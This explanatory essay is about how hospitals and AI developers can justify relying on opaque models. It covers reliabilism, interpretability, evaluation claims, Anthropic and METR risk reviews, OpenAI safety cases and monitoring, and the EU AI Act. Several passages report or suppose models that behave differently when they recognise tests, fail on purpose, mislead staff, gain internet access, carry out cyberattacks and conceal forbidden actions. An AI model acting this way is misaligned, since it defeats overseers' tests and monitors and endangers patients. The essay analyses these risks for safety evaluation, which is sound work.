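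### Reliable for which cases?

Suppose pharmacists have checked 10,000 of the assistant's answers and found 99% of them right. Of the 400 answers about children, 92% were right. Only 20 of those 400 were about children with kidney disease, and 14 of the 20 (70%) were right. A nurse now asks about a child with kidney disease. Which figure should she use to decide how far to trust the answer?

The cases in the smallest group are most like her patient, but they provide the least evidence. With 14 right out of 20, the true rate could easily be from 46% to 88%. If she also matches on the child's weight and other medicines, there may be no earlier cases left. Any definition of reliability as being right "most of the time" has this problem, because the rate depends on which cases we include.

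A sensible answer is to divide the cases by factors that change the assistant's accuracy, such as kidney disease but presumably not the day of the week. Identifying these factors takes some knowledge of both medicine and the assistant. Medical knowledge alone may not be enough, since language models also react to things a pharmacist would consider irrelevant, such as whether a question looks like a test.

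Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Some of the mismatch may reflect different medical customs rather than mistakes, but the system's American record was still a poor guide to its usefulness in those countries.

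A new context can also make a previously harmless feature cause a serious failure. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996, partly because engineers had reused Ariane 4 software that could not store a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) uses this case to discuss an objection from Humphreys, the philosopher who defined opacity. Humphreys thinks that a single very serious error can undermine the claim that a system is reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate.

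Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, inadequate or incorrect. For Ariane 5, the indicator was a formal check of the software, which would have found the fault. This explains a failure after it has happened, but a hospital needs to know in advance whether an indicator is missing. The hospital can at least count dangerous errors separately, so that thousands of correct answers to easy questions don't hide them.

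### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that testing cannot make a system safe enough for high-stakes use, because nobody can test every input. They think researchers also need to work out how the whole trained system is organised, as biologists do with an organism. This would involve identifying the working parts, finding out what each does and how they interact, and checking the account by experiment.

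Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. But researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport scanner with the same weakness might miss a gun with a misleading label.

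The CLIP example is a good reason to look inside a model, but a weaker reason to think we need to understand all of it. The researchers had found one kind of unit, and most of the model remained unexplained. Kästner and Crook's longest example also explains only part of a model, in this case an image classifier. Researchers traced how about 50,000 of its parameters detect curves, then built a curve detector by hand that responded in much the same way.

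They could answer that people who understand only some of a system's parts don't know what the others might do. That is true, so an explanation of one part can't replace tests of the whole. But if justified reliance required understanding the whole system, nobody could justify using any current large language model where the stakes are high. Some people would accept that conclusion. The drug comparison suggests the requirement is too strict, at least where new cases closely resemble the tested ones.

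### Whose belief has to be justified?

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that liberal democracies can't integrate opaque systems successfully unless the people who design, use or are affected by these systems can often accept the results. They think computational reliabilism could explain when believing the results is justified, but only if it includes a fuller account of the people involved.

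They argue that the whole process that leads to somebody's belief has to be reliable, including the person. Suppose a rescue robot shows a police officer the message "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The robot in their example also maps radiation, but the map is designed only for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory with a map that shows no danger.

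Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process must produce true beliefs at a higher rate to count as reliable when more is at stake. This would help with Grote's complaint that Durán and Jongsma's formal definition is a very low standard for a machine that sets chemotherapy doses. The definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable process that succeeds by luck.

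Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect what we are justified in believing. Durán and Jongsma instead account for the stakes by separating justified belief from justified action. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may be justified in believing the prediction, but that belief doesn't settle what they should do. Whether the stakes affect belief or only action, the hospital needs stronger evidence before it relies on a system for something dangerous.

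Most nurses and patients cannot assess that evidence themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to do it, using recognised standards and under constant scrutiny from other experts. Without free speech, critics could not expose a certifier's misconduct, and trust in certifiers would probably be unreasonable. The certifiers would also need a description of how developers built the system, which problems they foresaw, and what they did about them. This requires some transparency, but much less than a full explanation. Certification still depends on good evidence, and a test result from the wrong class of cases would mislead a certifier too.

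### When the system can recognise the test

By Durán's standard, the hospital's assistant should be reliable across the range of questions that nurses will ask on the wards. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect test record comes from outside that range. Random, unannounced checks of its answers on the wards would be better evidence, because they sample the questions nurses actually ask. Even these checks might be weak evidence about emergencies if they happened to cover only routine questions and the assistant behaves differently when more is at stake.

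Suppose that the assistant behaves equally well everywhere, but the hospital has only the test record. On Goldman's view, a nurse who believes its answers is justified because a reliable process produced her belief, even if nobody can show that the process is reliable. This is little help to the managers, who have to defend their decision to use the assistant. Schmidt and Blatt point out that people who act responsibly must be able to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, and Durán and Formanek also require such reasons. The hospital has no good reason to think the assistant reliable until it has evidence that the assistant's behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests.

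### Two models in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to help diagnose pneumonia. The first adds up points for six measurements, such as temperature and oxygen level, and any doctor can read its rules. The second is a neural network that examines chest X-rays, and nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Neither can detect when it is being tested. The hospital tries both on 1,000 of its own recent patients, chosen at random from those whose data was not used in training. The readable model diagnoses 880 of them correctly, and the opaque one 940.

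In this hospital, the record justifies relying on the opaque model. The readable model would make about 60 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and being able to read its rules doesn't make up for that. The difference is real, since the margin of error is about two percentage points for each model, and next month's patients will probably be much like last month's.

The kind of mistake could still change the decision. Suppose the opaque model missed 40 cases of pneumonia and raised 20 false alarms, while the readable one missed 30 and raised 90. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 420 for the opaque model and 390 for the readable one, so the readable model is slightly better. The hospital has to count both kinds of mistake to find this out, but it doesn't need to understand either model.

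A second hospital wants to use the models. It has different X-ray machines and older patients, so its doctors can learn very little from the 94%. The 88% may not hold there either, but the doctors can read the rules and look for problems. One rule gives points for a blood protein level above 100 milligrams per litre. The second hospital's laboratory reports the same protein in milligrams per decilitre, so a level of 100 appears as 10, and almost nobody would get the points. A doctor who spots this can correct it before the model is used. She can also see that the rule about temperature will miss some older patients, who often have pneumonia without a fever, but she can't tell from the rules how many.

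Nobody can read the network in this way, but engineers can still learn something about it. Grote reports that many models for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on things like text markers and the edges of the image. Suppose a heat map suggests that this network uses a marker printed by the first hospital's portable X-ray machine, which staff use for the sickest patients. To test this, the engineers cover the marker, and the network's accuracy in the first hospital falls to 85%. The second hospital's portable machines print no marker, so the engineers predict that the network will do worse there. The second hospital then runs both models on 400 patients without showing the results to the doctors.

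| Test | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 1,000 patients | 88% | 94% |
| First hospital, with the marker covered | 88% | 85% |
| Second hospital, 400 patients | 86% | 82% |
| Second hospital, 400 other patients, after retraining the opaque model without markers | 86% | 93% |

The third row shows that the 94% did not carry over to the second hospital, but it doesn't settle which model is better there, since a gap of four points could be due to chance. For now, the readable model is the more sensible choice there, because its record is at least as good and doctors can anticipate some of its mistakes. Grote would expect something like this. He prefers interpretable models in medicine partly because he thinks their performance will be more stable from place to place, though he admits that this is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

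After the retraining, the opaque model is clearly more accurate in the second hospital as well, and the doctors there are justified in relying on it. The engineers still understand very little of the network. They predicted and corrected a failure using what they learned about the marker, but the justification for the 93% figure comes from the 400 new patients. A third hospital would need its own test, because the network may depend on something else that nobody has noticed.

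## What should an evaluation establish, and how much interpretability does it need?

The third hospital should choose the wording of its claim about the X-ray network before it runs any tests, because a claim's wording determines what evidence it needs, including how much anyone has to understand about the model. A few hundred patients are enough to support the claim that the network usually agrees with the hospital's radiologists, but nobody could collect enough patients to support the claim that it will never miss a case of pneumonia for a reason the hospital hasn't thought of.

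### Three claims about one assistant

A useful template is "this system, in this configuration, shows this behaviour at no more than this rate, in this kind of use, with this confidence." The hospital could fill it in for its dosing assistant in at least three ways.

| | Weak claim | Moderate claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and configuration | Current version, with a pharmacist reading every answer first | Current version, answering nurses directly | Current version, with any instructions and tools |
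| Behaviour | Recommends an unsafe dose | Recommends an unsafe dose | Deliberately misleads staff about a dose |
| Highest rate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Kind of use | Questions like last month's, about adults | Adults and children, for the next three months | Anything, including situations nobody has tested |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Evidence from tests | 400 questions, with at most 3 unsafe answers | 30,000 answers about adults and 30,000 about children, with no unsafe dose | 3 billion answers would not be enough |
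| Understanding of the model | None | Enough to choose the right tests | Enough to rule out a hidden cause |

The weak claim allows a few failures. With one, two or three failures, the 3 in the 3/n limit becomes roughly 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8. Three unsafe answers in 400 therefore give a limit of 7.8/400, just under 1 in 50. That rate would be far too high for an assistant working alone, but it may be acceptable if a pharmacist catches nearly all the mistakes. Evaluators can support the weak claim without looking inside the model.

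The moderate claim takes much more work to establish. An assistant that only just met it would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 answers without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000, nearly thirty times lower than the claimed rate. If a pharmacist took two minutes to mark each answer, the 60,000 answers would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it missed a fifth of the unsafe doses, 30,000 answers with no detected failures would support only a claim of 1 in 8,000. The hospital would need 37,500 such answers to support the moderate claim.

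This claim is also about the future, so the hospital has to say which changes would make it no longer apply, such as a new version of the model or a new ward. Some understanding of the model helps test the claim. If engineers found that the assistant reads a patient's weight from only one field of the record, the hospital would know to test records where that field is empty. They might also find internal signs that the assistant recognises test questions, which would be reason to distrust the whole result.

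The strong claim would require at least 3 billion clean answers, even if the assistant could not recognise a test. A hospital that asks a million questions a year would need 3,000 years to collect them. If the assistant can recognise tests, it could give that many good answers only because it knew it was being tested. The hospital would need a proof, or an account of the network complete enough to rule out the behaviour, and nobody can supply either for a large language model.

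### Three ways for the risk to be low

The hospital may not need the strong claim, because its main concern is harm to patients. A model that would try to mislead staff does no harm if it can't do so convincingly or if somebody always notices. So an argument for safety can rest on what the model would do, what it can do, or the safeguards around it.

Say the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden tendency to mislead. If it has one, there is a 1% chance that it could write a convincing false justification for a dose, and if it could, a 20% chance that the pharmacists' checks would miss it. The risk is then 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 1 in 5,000. A later version writes much better, so the last two figures rise to 50% and 40%. The risk is now 2%, a hundred times higher, although nobody has learned anything new about the assistant's tendencies.

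An argument from inability, which says a model is safe because it can't cause the harm in question, can be sound for one release and no longer hold for the next. It needs the least interpretability of any safety argument, because testers can give the model hard tasks and see whether it fails. The exception is a model that fails on purpose, which may be easier to detect by looking at its activations.

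### Anthropic's claim and METR's reviews

AI developers have started to publish arguments of this kind about their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They called the document a risk report because they were only estimating the risk, and "safety case" might imply that they had shown it to be below a level chosen in advance.

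An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot with access to additional evidence. Both endorsed the risk estimate but doubted parts of the argument for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a more elaborate argument in eight main claims. Several of them correspond to the three ways for risk to be low:

- Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed.
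- Severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour in general, is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last of these is rather weak, so for pervasive misalignment the argument has to rely on the other two. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and its tests of their alignment. None of the four is stronger than "unlikely", and two are only "somewhat unlikely".

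Several weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one if they would fail for different reasons. If a misaligned model had a one in five chance of passing each of three independent checks, its chance of passing all three would be one in 125. But if recognising a test were enough to pass every check, that chance could be as high as one in five. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

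Words such as "low" also leave the rate in the template blank, which makes it hard to say what would refute the claim. Such ratings can still change with the evidence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August after cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

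In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

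METR can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe while rejecting much of its argument, because the conclusion is true if the models are not capable enough, whatever their aims. Showing that the models are not misaligned would take far more evidence, because that claim covers behaviour nobody has seen. Interpretability probably contributed little to METR's agreement, since the evidence about capabilities comes mostly from watching what models can do.

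Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing.

A later review with much more access shows how soon developers might be unable to argue that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself, drawing on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other unpublished data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic itself thought AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the point at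 which it thinks the danger may begin, but was less confident of this than before. METR (2026) had also reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, and did not think that report adequately supported its conclusion.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that the arguments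 will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models eight days earlier, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before release. The company's leading models now train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

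Anyone with access could test the last of these claims by giving the order a thousand times and measuring the delay, without understanding anything about the model. It is harder to judge whether 35 seconds is fast enough, because that depends on what the model could do in that time. And a sandbox that contains today's model may not contain one that is better at finding security flaws in software.

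Interpretability has a definite but modest role in this system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and finally people. A probe can be useful there without explaining anything, as long as it reacts to the right cases often enough. The later layers can correct some of its false alarms, but they can't correct its misses unless something else sends them those cases.

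OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence and says that each falls short somewhere. They suit different claims:

- Fixed tests can give a rate for a known behaviour, but only on the kinds of prompt in the test.
- Monitoring, which OpenAI supplements with deployment simulation, gives rates closer to those in real use.
- In adversarial auditing, people or programs try hard to make the model misbehave. One success refutes a claim that it never does something, but says little about how often ordinary users will see it.

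If an auditor needed 10,000 contrived prompts to get the assistant to recommend one unsafe dose, the rate of unsafe recommendations to nurses could still be far lower than one in 10,000, or far higher if the contrived prompts missed a common problem.

### From an MRI to a set of tools

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a much larger role for interpretability. He hoped for something like a very accurate MRI scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a finished model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could then use training to correct a problem and scan the model again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

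Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the mechanisms of neural networks, argued a few weeks later in his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that this kind of reliability was out of reach. Existing tools leave part of every large model unexplained, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. But Nanda didn't think reading a model's outputs would be highly reliable either. He wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

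An unreliable scan could still be very useful. The hospital thought there was a 10% chance that its assistant behaves well only when nothing real is at stake, and no number of passed tests could lower that figure. Suppose a scan detects 90% of such assistants and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 assistants had the problem, the scan would miss 10 of them and clear 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 10 of the 865 cleared assistants would have the problem, and a clean scan would lower the hospital's estimate from 10% to about 1.2%.

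That is not nearly enough for the strong claim, but it is evidence that ordinary tests could not provide. It is hard, though, to know that the scan detects 90% of hidden problems. Researchers can plant problems in models and see whether the scan finds them. Anthropic did this in an exercise that Amodei describes, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. But a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose during training. The scan might detect only 30% of the problems that arise in training, in which case a clean scan would lower the 10% only to about 7.6%.

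By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). They choose problems where their skills give them an advantage, and they measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real aim and which researchers can score today.

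Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* starts with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers were able to suppress that awareness by finding one relevant thing inside the model and changing it, without a full account of how the model works.

One objection to this programme is that proxy tasks reward useful tools over understanding. If the task is to spot wrong answers, a probe that relies on an accidental pattern can score higher than a careful account of the mechanism, and a team that follows the scores will keep the probe. The probe may then fail in a new context, as the ordinary probe in the study by Huang and colleagues did when the currency changed.

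The fairly clear remedy in that case is to add the new currency to the proxy task. If understanding helps in new contexts, methods that provide it will score better on a task that includes those contexts. The objection is stronger for problems that nobody can yet reproduce, such as concealment by models much more capable than today's. No task for these problems has known right answers, so researchers who work only on what they can score might never develop the understanding they would need. However, years of attempts at full reverse-engineering have not produced that understanding for a large model either.

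Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network by breaking it into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

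Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this happens, claims based on reading a model's reasoning get weaker, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. Monitors that read activations might make up for some of the loss.

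Models have also behaved in ways that need explaining, including carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. An explanation helps evaluators decide how much of an earlier claim about a model they can keep. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a child an adult dose. If engineers can show that a missing weight caused the error, the hospital can keep using the assistant for children whose weight is on record. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital has to stop using it for all children, and perhaps for adults too.

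Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to situations very different from those it covered, but developers can't yet rely on this. Anthropic wants interpretability to help predict what a given kind of training will change. Such predictions would give the hospital reason to believe or doubt that a correction made for paracetamol also applies to morphine.

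This could support better moderate claims by showing testers where to look and catching some failures that the tests missed. None of it would support a claim about everything a model might do, which Amodei's scan was meant to come close to supporting.

### A graded standard in law

The European Union's AI Act also treats transparency as a matter of degree. Article 13 requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which depends on the duties the Act gives developers and these organisations, such as human oversight.

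Article 13 mostly requires information about behaviour. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and by what measure, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. These items match most of the blanks in the template. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable", and the article does not require anyone to be able to write the model's algorithm by hand.

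The hospital can't rely on Article 13 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI used in listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Software that recommends doses would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

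Even then, the Act will not specify how accurate or transparent a dosing assistant must be. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more of the detail, and their slow progress was one of the main reasons for the delay. A supplier could clearly report a failure rate of 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000, and in either case the hospital would still have to decide whether to let nurses use the assistant without a pharmacist.
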